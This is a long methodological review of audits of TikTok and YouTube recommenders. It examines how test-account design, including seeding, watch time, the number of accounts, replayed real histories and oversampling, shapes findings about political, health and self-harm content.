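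The last four accounts watched videos from both sides of US politics and ran for nine days in January 2026. The researchers scored the balance of their feeds from 1 (every video supported Donald Trump or other right-leaning politics) to −1 (every video was on the other side). The score moved from about −0.7 to −0.8, or from roughly 85% left-leaning videos to 90%, whereas earlier audits had found TikTok pushing accounts to the right. Pecher and colleagues suggest that news events at the time may explain part of their result. It is hard to conclude more from four accounts over nine days.

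### Too high for some users, too low for others

Kaplan and colleagues' betting account also began with 25 search results, and betting then made up 44.5% of its feed. After the same number of videos, the feeds of Pecher and colleagues' vaccine accounts were about 1% on topic. The audits covered different topics, and one used a phone app while the other used the website. The betting account also skipped everything off topic, while the vaccine accounts liked every cooking video they were shown.

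That habit probably explains little of the gap for vaccines, since cooking made up only about 5% of those accounts' feeds, according to the appendix. It may have mattered more for flat earth and climate change, where cooking made up about a quarter. Cooking videos are so plentiful that some appeared early on, and each like signalled TikTok to show more. The climate accounts had almost nothing else to like. Pecher and colleagues did not run accounts that ignored cooking, so it isn't known how much of their "neutralising effect" would have remained without those likes.

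The audit's climate figure may therefore be far too low for someone who cares about the climate, never watches cooking and follows several climate campaigners. Its accounts never followed anyone. The political figure of 43 videos a day is too high for someone who glances at an occasional political video and likes none of them. An auditor who used only the politics method could report that TikTok fills feeds with whatever divisive topic a user searches for, while one who used only the climate method, or who added cooking first, could report that TikTok steers people toward safe topics.

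Both reports would be accurate about the accounts they tested, but neither auditor would know how many people have such histories. That number matters more when the results are this far apart. If all the recipes had given around 5%, an auditor would not need to worry much about which one most resembled real users.

### How a search-seeded history differs from a real one

The TikTok users who donated data to Zannettou and colleagues had each made about 40 recorded searches and viewed about 26,500 videos, or one search for every 660 videos. Twenty-five videos would be about 0.1% of a real history like theirs, but they make up the entire history of a new test account.

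| | Pecher and colleagues' accounts | Ordinary users | Did Pecher and colleagues vary it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of interests | One divisive topic, or that and cooking | Usually many | Yes, by adding cooking |
| Source of the first videos | The first 51 results of a search | Mostly the feed itself | No |
| Timing | 25 videos in a day, just before the audit | Months or years of viewing | Only by repeating the seeding after three days |
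| Signals | Watched to the end, liked and bookmarked | Zannettou and colleagues' donors liked 6–12% of videos from accounts they didn't follow | No |
| Age of the account | A few days | Often years | No |

The strength of the signal is the best tested of the differences that Pecher and colleagues did not examine. Jamie and colleagues' accounts had all searched for mental health terms, but those that lingered on the topic in the feed got about four times as much of it as those that avoided it. But these accounts differed in how they watched the feed, not in how they treated the search results. Pecher and colleagues always combined watching, liking and bookmarking, and leave other combinations to future work. Hardly anyone bookmarks every video they finish, so an account that does gives TikTok clearer information about its interests than most people do, which should make its feed narrower than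 theirs.

Starting from the top search results could raise or lower a figure. Search tends to put popular videos first, and these may be milder than what a committed believer watches. The choice of search phrases also matters, because the researchers kept only those that returned relevant videos. For some topics, often climate change, TikTok shows a notice that the topic isn't available, so the climate accounts could start only from videos that TikTok allows in search results.

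Timing might also matter. A burst of 25 videos yesterday strongly suggests what someone wants today, so it could produce a higher share than the same 25 videos spread over a year. Its effect might also fade faster than that of a long habit. Experiments on the order and persistence of seeding can test this.

New accounts necessarily lack a history of use, which Pecher and colleagues list among their limitations. TikTok may try out more unrelated videos on a new account than on an old one, which would make the measured share of videos on the topic too low. It may also recognise automated accounts. The researchers checked their browsers against bot detectors, and TikTok banned only one account, after a fault made it appear to have left the United States. TikTok could still have treated the other accounts differently from those run by people.

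### Earlier designs on YouTube

Papadamou, Zannettou and colleagues (2020), in *It is just a flu*, asked how watch history affects the pseudoscience that YouTube recommends. They built three accounts that differed only in whether their watch history contained science videos, pseudoscience videos or both. They also collected recommendations from a browser with no account and from YouTube's API. The topics were COVID-19, vaccines, masks and the flat earth.

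The researchers first looked for the smallest number of videos an account had to watch before YouTube's recommendations became substantially more personal, and arrived at 22. Watch history then considerably changed search results and the recommendations next to a video. Pseudoscience was more common in search results than in those recommendations or on the homepage, and it was more common for older subjects such as the flat earth than for COVID-19.

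The software interface gave results similar to those of the browser without an account. An audit that relies on the interface therefore measures what is recommended to someone with no history, however many videos it collects.

Papadamou and colleagues could measure pseudoscience only roughly. They paid people to label the videos used to train their classifier, and the three labels for each video agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. Their definition of pseudoscience also included astrology and meditation. The classifier was right 79% of the time. The team reviewed by hand every video it flagged in the experiments, which corrected false alarms but didn't find the pseudoscience it had missed, so the true rates were probably somewhat higher than the reported ones.

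The figure of 22 videos found its way into later work. Lahsaini, Lechiakh and Maurer (2024), in *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media*, cite it as the minimum and had their accounts watch between 70 and 130 videos before studying what YouTube recommended about abortion. They used six accounts, three for each kind of search:

| Search | Histories of the three accounts |
|---|---|
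| Neutral: only the word "abortion" | Feminist; anti-feminist; none |
| Loaded: phrases such as "abortion causes cancer" and "home abortion" | Medical lectures; conspiracy theories; none |

Each bot account started from its search results, watched each video for about ten seconds and moved on to the abortion videos that YouTube recommended beside it. The bots collected 11,174 different videos. Of the most prominent recommendations, 58.4% favoured abortion rights and 4% were misleading. Lahsaini and colleagues conclude that watch history did not substantially affect the type of video recommended, but they report some differences. For instance, the account with a feminist history was more likely to encounter anti-abortion videos.

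The low rate of misinformation is more persuasive because the searches were loaded. If an account that searches for "abortion reversal pills" gets few misleading videos, one that uses neutral search terms would probably get even fewer. But the bots watched and collected only videos with "abortion" in the title, so the 4% leaves out any misleading video about herbal remedies that doesn't have the word in its title. The study also doesn't estimate how often YouTube recommends abortion videos.

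The finding about watch history seems to contradict Papadamou and colleagues, but history had very different amounts of influence in the two designs. After searching, the abortion accounts watched only abortion videos, so the video on the screen may have determined most of what YouTube recommended next to it, whatever the account had watched the week before. Each history also belonged to a single account, so two feminist accounts might have differed at least as much as the feminist and anti-feminist accounts did.

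Haroon and colleagues avoided that problem in their 2023 audit by training 100,000 accounts on 100 political videos each. YouTube recommended more videos that matched an account's politics, and for right-leaning accounts this tendency increased as they followed the recommendations further. Channels the researchers classed as problematic, such as those promoting conspiracy theories, never accounted for more than 2.5% of recommendations, but about 36% of the accounts received at least one recommendation from such a channel.

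A common objection to audits like this is that the accounts watch more extreme material than real people do. Chen and colleagues' data partly support it, since a handful of their participants did most of the extremist viewing. Someone who has watched 100 far-right videos in a row and nothing else must be rare. The 36% figure applies to the mixture of viewing histories that the researchers chose, so it does not measure the proportion of YouTube users who come across a conspiracy channel.

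The objection has less force against a comparison between accounts. If right-leaning accounts get more problematic videos the further they follow recommendations, that shows how YouTube treated such watch histories, even if few people have them. Test accounts can also be less extreme than the people they stand in for. In Chen and colleagues' study, subscribers did most of the viewing of extremist channels, so an account that watches videos without subscribing may get fewer videos from such channels than a real enthusiast would.

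### Typical teenagers and vulnerable ones

Campaigners also use test accounts, and platforms usually respond that real people don't behave like these accounts. A recent example is *The Looks Trap*, a December 2026 report by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group formerly called the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The report is about "looksmaxxing", which means trying to change one's appearance drastically through severe diets, unregulated drugs or deliberate injury to the face.

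*TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos…* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a test in which researchers created six test accounts set up as 13-year-old boys in the United States, Britain and Ireland. During two hours of scrolling, the accounts paused on and liked videos about appearance, fitness and muscle building. In the second hour, seven in ten recommended posts were about body image or looksmaxxing, and one in four broke TikTok's own rules. Five of the six accounts got at least one post about suicide or self-harm, and three got several harmful posts in a row towards the end.

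A TikTok spokesperson, Mahsau Cullinane, replied that the experiment did not reflect how real teenagers typically use the app. The company added that six simulated accounts could not represent every teenager's experience, and pointed to the safety features in teenagers' accounts and the keyword filters available to parents. The campaigners were instead concerned with vulnerable users. In a passage of their report quoted by Faisal, they said harmful content was nearly impossible to avoid "for some of the most vulnerable users". On that view, a boy who worries about his body may use the app just as the simulated accounts did.

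Both positions can be true, because an experience can be unusual among teenagers overall but common among vulnerable ones. The report's figures allow a partial check of both.

TikTok has a point about how the accounts behaved. They received 6,781 posts in total, or about 1,130 each in one two-hour sitting, which is one every 6.4 seconds. Zannettou and colleagues' donors took five to ten days to view that many. The donors were not 13-year-olds, and some teenagers do scroll for two hours, but the pace was fast for a boy who was also stopping to look at videos that worried him.

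The figures about speed are also weaker than they look because each is the fastest result among six accounts. The Center for Countering Digital Harm's campaign page, *Protect Kids from Online Harm*, leads with the eight minutes it took for one account to get harmful looksmaxxing content. Another account got suicide or self-harm content within five minutes. If a topic made up 0.5% of every feed from the start, an account seeing one post every 6.4 seconds would wait an average of 21 minutes to see it. The fastest of six accounts would wait less than four minutes on average, and the fastest of 60 well under a minute. A short time to the first video may therefore reflect the number of accounts as much as the feed.

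The page also reports 19 times as many recommendations about suicide and self-harm after the researchers "simulated worsening body anxiety". Faisal says this increase occurred between the first hour and the second. If the accounts behaved more anxiously in the second hour, part of the increase was a response to that change and not the algorithm's doing alone. Keeping some accounts' behavior the same in both hours would have shown how much the feed escalated by itself. The figure also lacks a starting level, so the increase could be from one such post to 19 or from ten to 190.

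TikTok's objection to the number of accounts is weaker against the main finding. Six accounts are enough to show what the feed can do, and TikTok can't blame an unusual user when a quarter of the posts in a feed break its own rules, although that proportion depends on how the campaigners read its policies. Six accounts are too few to estimate how often this happens, even to boys who behave exactly as the test accounts did. If three of six such accounts are shown a run of self-harm content, the 95% confidence interval for the true proportion runs from about 12% to 88%.

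The Center for Countering Digital Hate also tried to simulate vulnerable users in an earlier test, *Deadly by Design* (2022), which used new TikTok accounts set to age 13 in four countries. Good Morning America's *TikTok pushes harmful content to teens every 39 seconds, new report claims* reports that there were eight accounts, and that the four with "loseweight" in their usernames counted as "vulnerable". If all eight behaved alike, comparing the two groups would measure how TikTok responds to the username, which is at best a crude stand-in for an eating disorder.

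Accounts of what those eight users did also differ. The Center for Countering Digital Hate wrote that they paused on videos about body image and mental health. According to an Associated Press story in The Star, *TikTok boosts posts about eating disorders, suicide* (2022), they liked videos about self-harm and eating disorders. A feed that moves from gym videos to self-harm has introduced a new subject, while one that shows more self-harm videos to someone who likes them has continued an existing interest. A post about body image may also be about an eating disorder, so whether the feed introduced the subject depends on how the researchers labelled the videos the accounts liked.

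More test accounts can't show whether vulnerable teenagers really pause and like in this way. Griffiths and colleagues found that people with eating disorders got many more dieting videos than healthy people did, so feeds of this kind do reach people who are ill, but the study did not establish that the participants had behaved like the campaigners' accounts. The French donation project accepts only adults, and a 13-year-old's watch history is harder to get than almost anyone's. TikTok has those histories and could count how many boys of that age have a feed in which a quarter of the posts break its rules, but its reply, as Faisal reports it, doesn't include that number.

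## Experiments that vary the audit method

Some researchers have run two versions of an audit at the same time, changing one thing between them, to measure how much the design of a test-account study affects its results. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) did this in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* because earlier YouTube audits had produced contradictory results. Two had reached opposite conclusions about whether the recommender leans left or right, but they also differed in how long their accounts watched each video and which videos the accounts started from.

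### One video against thirty-two

Chandio and colleagues had each test account first watch 32 training videos. The niche videos came from Reddit forums on subjects such as the flat earth and averaged 25,000 views. The mainstream videos were on the same subjects, but were popular results from YouTube searches such as "flat earth debunked" and averaged 5.9 million views. The account then opened one seed video, which was on an unrelated subject and had either 7,100 views or over 3.8 million.

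Five accounts with the same training each followed recommendations for ten steps from the seed and recorded at least 40 recommendations on each page. They took different routes, for instance by always choosing the top recommendation or always the bottom one. The researchers joined the five records into a tree and collected eight trees for each combination of training set and seed.

They kept the accounts they were comparing within seconds of each other, because new uploads constantly change what YouTube can recommend. Even so, two identical accounts get somewhat different recommendations. Chandio and colleagues measured this ordinary variation by comparing trees from the same set-up, and subtracted it:

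effect = difference between set-ups − difference between identical runs

Their main outcome was the average view count of the recommended videos, a rough measure of whether YouTube favoured popular or niche material.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Effect on average views | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | Mainstream seed | 0.84 million | 0.34–1.33 million |
| Training set | Niche seed | 1.82 million | 1.46–2.19 million |
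| Seed video | Mainstream training | 1.51 million | 0.73–2.31 million |
| Seed video | Niche training | 2.87 million | 2.68–3.05 million |

Chandio and colleagues see strong evidence here of a recency bias, in which the latest video can outweigh many earlier ones, but the table supports a weaker claim. The effect of changing the seed was clearly larger than the training effects only after niche training. After mainstream training it was 1.51 million, less than one of the two training effects, and its interval overlaps both of theirs. Still, one video had about as much influence as 32, which is striking.

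The averages behind these effects raise another doubt. The researchers split the eight trees for each combination into two groups of four, one to test the training set and the other to test the seed. The table gives average views in millions.

| Training | Seed | Group used to test training | Group used to test the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Mainstream | 7.15 | 10.71 |
| Mainstream | Niche | 4.32 | 7.78 |
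| Niche | Mainstream | 4.94 | 4.93 |
| Niche | Niche | 1.80 | 1.72 |

Changing the seed made a difference of about 3 million views in both groups. Changing the training set made a difference of 2.2 to 2.5 million in the first group but 5.8 to 6.1 million in the second, about twice as much as the seed. These differences don't include the correction for ordinary variation, and the two groups may have run at different times. But an auditor with only the second group would probably have concluded that older history matters more than the latest video. The average for the same mainstream set-up also differed by 3.56 million between groups, which is more than any effect in the first table.

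The design also can't separate the effect of recently watched videos from the effect of the video on the screen. Chandio and colleagues collected the recommendations beside videos on a path that began at the seed, and YouTube may choose those recommendations to match the current video, regardless of what the account watched earlier. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) provides some evidence that it does. When the study's accounts opened a video from a left-wing channel, 41% of the recommendations beside it were from the political left before training, compared with 42% after the accounts had watched 40 such videos. Watch history mattered more for right-wing videos, where the corresponding share rose from 12% to 28%.

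To test recency itself, an auditor could have one account watch the seed before the training set and another watch it after, then compare their homepages.

The largest effect in Chandio and colleagues' study came from how far the accounts followed the recommendations. Recommended videos averaged 13.7 million views at the first step and 6.0 million at the tenth, where they also came from fewer channels. The number of steps an auditor follows could therefore determine whether the audit concludes that YouTube promotes popular videos or leads people to less popular ones.

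### Logging in, clearing history and watching to the end

Chandio and colleagues paid $8 a month for each test account, and an account that watches hour-long videos to the end occupies a computer the whole time. They therefore tested whether auditors could use methods that needed less money and computer time.

They found no significant difference between logged-in accounts and logged-out browsers that kept YouTube's cookies, the small files a site uses to recognise a returning browser, and concluded that a browser with cookies is as good as an account. But the 95% interval for the effect on average views runs from −0.90 to +0.99 million, so it does not rule out a difference as large as the 0.84 million they treated as real when they changed the training set.

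The results for watch time are even less certain. The researchers compared accounts that watched all of each video with accounts that watched half, then half with a quarter, and a quarter with a tenth. None of the differences was significant, but the interval for half against a quarter runs from −3.52 to +1.53 million views, so the experiment could easily have missed a change of 2 million in the average.

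Chandio and colleagues suggest that YouTube may count a video as watched after about 30 seconds. A tenth of a long video often lasts longer than that, but this would not help an auditor of a short-video feed, where a tenth of a video may be two seconds. In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025), longer watching produced a more sustained drift away from the starting topic.

After the same mainstream training, accounts whose watch history was cleared got recommendations averaging 12.3 million views, compared with 8.5 million for accounts that kept their history. Once the researchers subtracted ordinary variation, the effect of clearing the history was 2.65 million views (1.82 to 3.46 million). The recommendations also covered different subjects.

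This shows that YouTube responds to deletion, but not that a cleared account behaves like a new one. Chandio and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the two. Liu and colleagues deleted the videos their accounts had watched, one at a time. Alt-right and left-wing videos then disappeared from the ten homepage recommendations they checked, and right-wing videos fell from 24% to 4%. Videos from channels critical of religion fell from 32% to 24%, which was not a significant change. An audit that reuses accounts, or cleans volunteers' accounts between tests as Juneja and colleagues did, may therefore carry some effects of one test into the next.

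### Repeating the TikTok audits

Synchronised runs show how much the audit method affects results at one moment. Researchers have to repeat the audit to find out how long a result lasts.

Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, ran pairs of accounts on TikTok's website in the summer of 2021. One account in each pair only scrolled, while the other also followed creators, liked posts or watched some for longer. They ran each scenario about 20 times. Following creators changed the feed more than liking posts or watching them for longer. They warned that their findings might be accurate for only a short time.

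In January and February 2025, Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues tried to repeat this audit and parts of Vombatkere and colleagues' study. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* reports on 17 scenarios, most with a single pair of accounts that each watched up to 1,000 videos over four sessions.

| Earlier finding | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Following creators changes the feed most | Watching for longer came first, then following |
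| The feeds of two identical accounts overlap by 35% | 10% |
| Watching more than 75% of a video adds little | Little effect below 100%, and a strong one at 400% |
| 30–50% of videos match the user's interests | About 36% |

The new ranking of watching and following is based on small changes in a few pairs of feeds. Mosnar and colleagues measured how the similarity of hashtags between the two feeds in a pair changed from the first 125 videos to the last 125. Similarity fell by 1 to 2 percentage points when one twin watched certain videos for longer, and rose by 1.5 points when it followed creators. With only one or two pairs per scenario, differences of this size could be due to chance.

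Another of their measures, average views, gave a different result. They expected personalisation to lead to more niche videos, with fewer views. When accounts liked posts or followed creators at random, average views fell by 67%, compared with 18% for their twins. When accounts watched random videos for longer, views fell by only 2%, compared with 38% for their twins. An auditor using this measure might have concluded that liking and following matter most and that watching makes a feed less personal. Mosnar and colleagues warn that choosing a different measure can produce completely different findings.

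Watching may also have ranked first because it was the only action TikTok took into account. After the audit, the researchers used European data protection law to request the data TikTok held on their accounts. The watch histories were almost complete, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. The researchers found the same gap for ordinary accounts that used only the website, while actions in the phone app appeared as expected. If the recommender relies on the same records, the experiment compared watching with two actions that had no effect on most accounts.

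Boeker and Urman also used the website but did find effects of liking and following. One possible explanation is that TikTok changed how the website handles those actions without changing how much weight the recommender gives them. The same problem may affect Pecher and colleagues' audit of divisive topics, which also used the website and relied partly on likes.

The other rows of the table are uncertain too. The size of the fall in overlap since 2021 depends on which accounts the researchers compared. The 10% figure suggests that feeds have become much more varied, but the American control accounts in the 2025 location experiment overlapped by 25–38%. Only the 36% share of matching videos appears to have held, and it is not strong confirmation because the list of interests included hashtags as broad as "love", "fun" and "cat". The researchers also counted longer hashtags that contained a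 listed one, so a video tagged "education" would match "cat".

### How long an audit stays valid

The two sets of results are more than three years apart, and the videos, the platform and the method all changed in between. Mosnar and colleagues' accounts got an advertisement in about one in four videos and a livestream in about one in 20, far more than in the earlier studies. The original accounts had looked for videos about a 2021 sports event, so the researchers had to choose other interests for the new accounts. They also corrected what they saw as an error in the earlier work, where accounts sometimes spent less time on videos they were meant to like than on others. Such corrections improve the audit but make it harder to tell whether a new result reflects a change at TikTok.

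The work took about nine person-months, partly because the earlier code was incomplete or no longer available. When the researchers repeated four of their own scenarios a short time later, they found no significant differences. The evidence suggests that some results last for weeks and that several didn't hold after three and a half years. It doesn't show when those results stopped holding or whether TikTok's algorithm was the reason. Researchers could find out by repeating an unchanged audit every few months and running the old and new versions side by side whenever they had to alter it.

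Sometimes the features an audit studied disappear. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) describes features that researchers had documented in TikTok's explanations of its recommendations but that were gone by the time they wrote the paper.

Audits of TikTok in the United States may face a larger break between earlier and later results. Fortune (2026) reported that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, moved the American service in January 2026 into a joint venture that would retrain the recommendation algorithm on American data. Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter of 29 May complaining that the venture had given no timeline or status update, and asking whether it would retrain the whole core system or only part of it. Without that information, an auditor cannot tell whether American results from 2025 describe the current system.

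### How quickly an interest fades and returns

Kaplan and colleagues studied change over a much shorter period, the next few hundred videos, to find out whether TikTok users can get rid of a topic they no longer want. They first built up each account's feed around cooking, fitness or sports betting, until that topic made up between 38% and 44.5% of the feed. They then copied each account's feed history to new accounts, so that accounts with the same history could behave differently.

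The copies did not include the 25 search results that the original accounts had watched, because the method could reproduce only viewing in the feed. The experiment therefore tests how an interest fades after someone watches a topic in the feed, not how long the search itself has an effect.

In a preliminary test with cooking, pairs of copies each went through 200 more videos per account:

| What the copies did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in the feed |
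|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not interested" | 4.75% |

Pressing the button reduced cooking content to about the level seen by accounts that had never shown an interest in it. In the main experiment, which had five runs for each topic, the button worked significantly better than skipping in ten of the 15 runs. The researchers found no difference in the other five.

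For the next 200 videos, one copy in each group went back to watching the topic while the other kept skipping it or pressing the button. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" when the first copy got significantly more of the topic than the second.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

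These counts do not show that TikTok had retained the old interest, because all the accounts that relapsed had started watching the topic again, and a feed would also respond to a first-time viewer. A better comparison would have included a new account that began watching the topic at the same moment. If the topic returned to the old account's feed faster than it appeared in the new one's, the difference would measure how much the earlier viewing still affected recommendations.

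The numbers for betting may be lower because former betting viewers have fewer opportunities to signal a renewed interest. An account can do so only if the feed offers it a video on the topic, and new accounts that skipped every video got 17 cooking videos in 200 but only three about betting.

Some smaller relapses probably went uncounted because the researchers used a strict test, at the 99% level. If one account got 10 videos on the topic out of 200 and its twin got 24, the difference would not have counted. However, the test also treats the 200 videos as independent, when each one can depend on how the account responded to earlier ones. Two accounts that behaved identically might therefore differ more than the test assumes. The researchers could not check this in the last phase, because each run had only one account for each behaviour.

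The speed of these changes is easier to interpret when measured in videos rather than minutes. According to Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?* (2026), unwanted topics may return within minutes. But an account that skips each video after about a second gets through 200 in roughly four minutes, while the people who donated their TikTok data to Zannettou and colleagues took one to two days to get through that many.

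On YouTube, Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when an account gives no new signals. Their accounts watched 40 videos on one subject, and that subject then filled 20–37% of the homepage recommendations the researchers checked. Some accounts then only refreshed the page 40 times. The subject's share rose slightly, but not significantly. Watching 40 politically neutral news videos instead reduced the share by an average of 38%, and pressing "Not interested" on recommended videos reduced it by 88%. These results are from August 2022, with five accounts for each strategy and subject.

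The two experiments suggest that an interest fades because of what the account does next, and that waiting alone may have little effect. An auditor who seeds an account, leaves it alone for a day and then starts recording shouldn't assume that the seeding has worn off.

Real viewing histories give another estimate of how quickly interests fade. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (2025) carries a Washington Post analysis of 14.8 million videos shown to nearly 900 American TikTok users who shared their histories. The Post counted how many videos on a topic each person was shown in the 50 videos before and the 50 after a given video, and compared videos people finished with videos they skipped. It took an average of 1.3 skips to undo the effect of watching one video about cats or politics in full, and 2.2 for one about mental health.

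These histories are far more realistic than Kaplan and colleagues', but they can't isolate the effect of a skip. Someone who watches a video about anxiety to the end may be having a bad week, and may also search for the subject or linger on the next few videos. All of these could increase the amount of anxiety content in the feed, but the Post's method would attribute the whole increase to one video. TikTok called the method incomplete and said it did not reflect how its recommender works. The users had also chosen to share their data, and people who couldn't get rid of mental health videos may have been more eager to share theirs.

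### How common each behaviour is

An auditor can use experiments like these to decide which parts of a design need the most care. The YouTube results suggest that auditors should try more than one seed video, record recommendations at several depths, and report each depth separately. Running identical accounts in parallel is also worth the effort, because without them an auditor can't tell whether a gap of 3 million views is a real effect or ordinary variation.

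None of the experiments measured how many people behave like each test account. In the cooking test, accounts with the same past had 30.5%, 16% or 4.75% cooking in their feeds, depending on what they did next. Suppose that, among real people who are tired of cooking videos, 20% keep watching them anyway, 70% skip them and 10% press "Not interested". If their feeds responded as the test accounts' did, the average share would be

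0.2 × 30.5% + 0.7 × 16% + 0.1 × 4.75% ≈ 17.8%

If instead 10% kept watching, 20% skipped and 70% pressed the button, it would be about 9.6%.

A survey provides some evidence about which mixture is closer to the truth. Liu and colleagues asked 300 American YouTube users about the buttons tested in their study, and weighted the answers by age and gender. About 44% had not known that "Not interested", the most effective button, existed. Of those who knew about it and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it to try to stop them. If people who get unwanted recommendations are as likely to know about the button as the whole sample, a little under half of them have pressed it at least once.

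That is still very different from the behaviour of the test accounts, which tried to press the button 40 times in a row. The respondents also came from an online panel that people join to take paid surveys. They may know more about YouTube's menus than other people of the same age and gender, in which case the true share who have used the button is lower than the survey suggests.

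## Test accounts built from real histories and survey profiles

A replay account is a test account that watches the same videos a real person watched, in the recorded order. Researchers who use one know that at least one person had that viewing history, which they can't say of an account seeded with 25 search results.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used replay accounts to measure how much partisan viewing on YouTube comes from recommendations and how much from viewers' own choices. They argue that earlier methods could not separate the two, because viewing records don't show what people would have watched without recommendations, and accounts that follow every recommendation don't show what a person would have chosen. Their design compares an account that keeps replaying a real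 viewer's history with accounts that start from the same history and then follow recommendations.

### Four copies of one viewer

The histories came from the audience-measurement firm Nielsen, which tracked the desktop web browsing of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. Of these people, 48,026 opened at least one YouTube video and 4,583 watched at least 140. The researchers took runs of 120 consecutive videos from these 4,583 people, starting at random points and taking more runs from people who had been in the panel longer. This gave them 24,871 histories, and they chose 125 for the main experiment.

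In early 2023, four logged-in accounts watched the first 60 videos of each chosen history at the same time, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the real person's history. Another always opened the top video in the sidebar, a third picked at random from the first 30 sidebar videos, and the fourth picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage. The researchers repeated this two or three times for most histories, because identical accounts don't get identical recommendations.

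Each video got a political score based on its channel, negative for the left and positive for the right. The scores had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The researchers counted a video as far right if its score was more than two standard deviations above the average. This cut-off is statistical, so the category may include videos from channels that many people would just call conservative.

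They then subtracted one path from the other:

preference = score of the person's own videos − score of the videos reached by following recommendations

If a person's next 60 videos average 0.15 and the videos on the recommended path average 0.05, the preference is 0.10. A positive preference means that the person's videos were more right-wing on average than the recommended ones, and a negative preference means the opposite. The first 60 videos can't explain the difference, since all four accounts watched them.

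Hosseinmardi and colleagues' 2023 preprint compared the videos people chose with those watched by accounts that followed recommendations from the same starting point. For people who watched almost only centrist videos, the difference in partisanship was small, with an effect size below 0.2. It grew with the amount of far-right material in a person's history, and the heaviest far-right viewers chose much more partisan videos than the accounts did.

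The researchers also fitted an equation that predicts the difference from what the account watched in the first half:

| How the account chose videos | Baseline difference | Change per far-right video | Change per centrist video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the sidebar | 0.029 | +0.003 | −0.001 |
| Random, from the sidebar | 0.016 | +0.003 | +0.001 |
| Random, from the homepage | 0.047 | +0.002 | −0.001 |

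Twenty far-right videos among the first 60 would add 0.06, or three quarters of a standard deviation, to the predicted difference for the top of the sidebar.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues take the positive baselines to confirm that recommendations have a moderating effect. But as they write the equation, the baseline is the prediction for a history with no centrist, right-wing or far-right videos, unless they centred the counts first. About 30 centrist videos would cancel the 0.029 baseline. This calculation is rough because the coefficients are heavily rounded, but it makes the equation weak evidence about ordinary centrist viewers. The evidence about heavy far-right viewers is much stronger.

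Some people had watched several far-right videos in quick succession just before the accounts split. Earlier research had found that people watch more partisan videos after such a burst, but not whether the person or the recommender was responsible. In this experiment, a burst widened the difference between the person's path and the recommended one. This suggests that the burst reflected a change in the person's interests, and that the recommender was not overreacting to it.

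### Choosing from what YouTube offers

In the Annenberg School for Communication's press release about the study, *The YouTube Algorithm Isn’t Radicalizing People*, Hosseinmardi calls the difference "an intrinsic preference of users for such content" relative to the recommendations. The preference may not be intrinsic, because the real people were also using YouTube's recommendations when they chose their videos.

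Suppose YouTube offers a viewer 20 videos, two of them far right, and the viewer always clicks on one of those two. An account that picks at random would pick a far-right video 10% of the time, while the viewer picks one 100% of the time. The subtraction attributes the other 90 percentage points to preference. The viewer does prefer these videos, but might never have found them if YouTube hadn't offered them. The study estimates what people would watch if they followed recommendations without choosing, which is different from what they would watch if YouTube stopped recommending.

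Earlier recommendations may also have shaped the preference. In *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024), a person's previous interactions affect both what the recommender offers them and how they rate it. If YouTube introduced someone to a far-right channel in 2018, that person would enter the experiment already preferring it, and the subtraction would attribute that preference entirely to them. Chen and colleagues had the same problem when they treated a subscription as a sign that the viewer already wanted the videos.

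### How quickly YouTube forgets

A second experiment measured forgetting time, the number of videos an account must watch after a change of interests before its recommendations look like those of someone who never had the old interest. Each account watched 30 or 120 videos from one of 44 far-right histories, then 120 videos from the history of a randomly chosen centrist viewer.

A far-right history stopped affecting the sidebar about 30 videos after the switch, however long the history was. The homepage's average score also became moderate after about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared there 90 videos after the switch. The effect on the homepage declined more slowly for longer far-right histories.

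The homepage is probably a better test than the sidebar of what YouTube retains about an account. Sidebar recommendations partly match the video being watched, so the centrist videos that were playing may have caused some of the drop in the sidebar. The same problem affects Chandio and colleagues' results.

The accounts watched what the researchers describe as several months' worth of videos in two or three days. A person who watched only the minimum of 140 videos over the full 15 months would average about nine a month, and would need more than three months to watch 30 videos and nearly ten to watch 90. The switch was also abrupt, whereas someone losing interest in a subject may still click on an old favourite now and then, which would presumably slow the forgetting.

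### From 125 histories to the average user

Hosseinmardi and colleagues deliberately included many more far-right histories than a random draw would have produced. They had sorted the histories into eight groups by the news each contained, and used two of these groups in the main experiment.

| Group | Share of histories | Number in the experiment | Share of the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrist | About 66% | 32 | 26% |
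| Far right | 1.12% | 93 | 74% |
| The other six groups | About 33% | 0 | 0% |

The 1.12% seems to be a percentage of the 12,969 histories with at least a minute of news. The 144 far-right histories make up 0.6% of all 24,871 histories.

Oversampling the far right was sensible, because 125 histories drawn at random would have included only one or two from that group. But the results need weighting to describe the whole population. If the difference were 0.10 for far-right viewers and 0.01 for centrists, a plain average over the 125 histories would be 0.077. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the population would reduce it to about 0.012.

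The researchers weighted their results, but weights can't make up for the third of histories that belong to neither group. A separate experiment with mostly far-left viewers gave similar results, which partly fills this gap.

The 144 far-right histories came from 90 viewers, so a per-user average has to count each viewer once. The minimum of 140 videos excluded more than 90% of the panel members who used YouTube at all. YouTube has less data on these light viewers, so their recommendations may differ from those in the study in either direction.

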